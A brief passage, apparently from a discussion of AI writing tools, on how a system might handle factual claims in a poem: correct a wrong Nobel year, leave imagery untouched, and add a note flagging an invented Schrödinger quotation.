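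The user could settle some ambiguous claims in advance by saying whether quotations must be real. Without that instruction, the system could correct the Nobel year, leave the stars and the Liffey as written, and add a note under the poem saying that Schrödinger's remark to his wife is invented.
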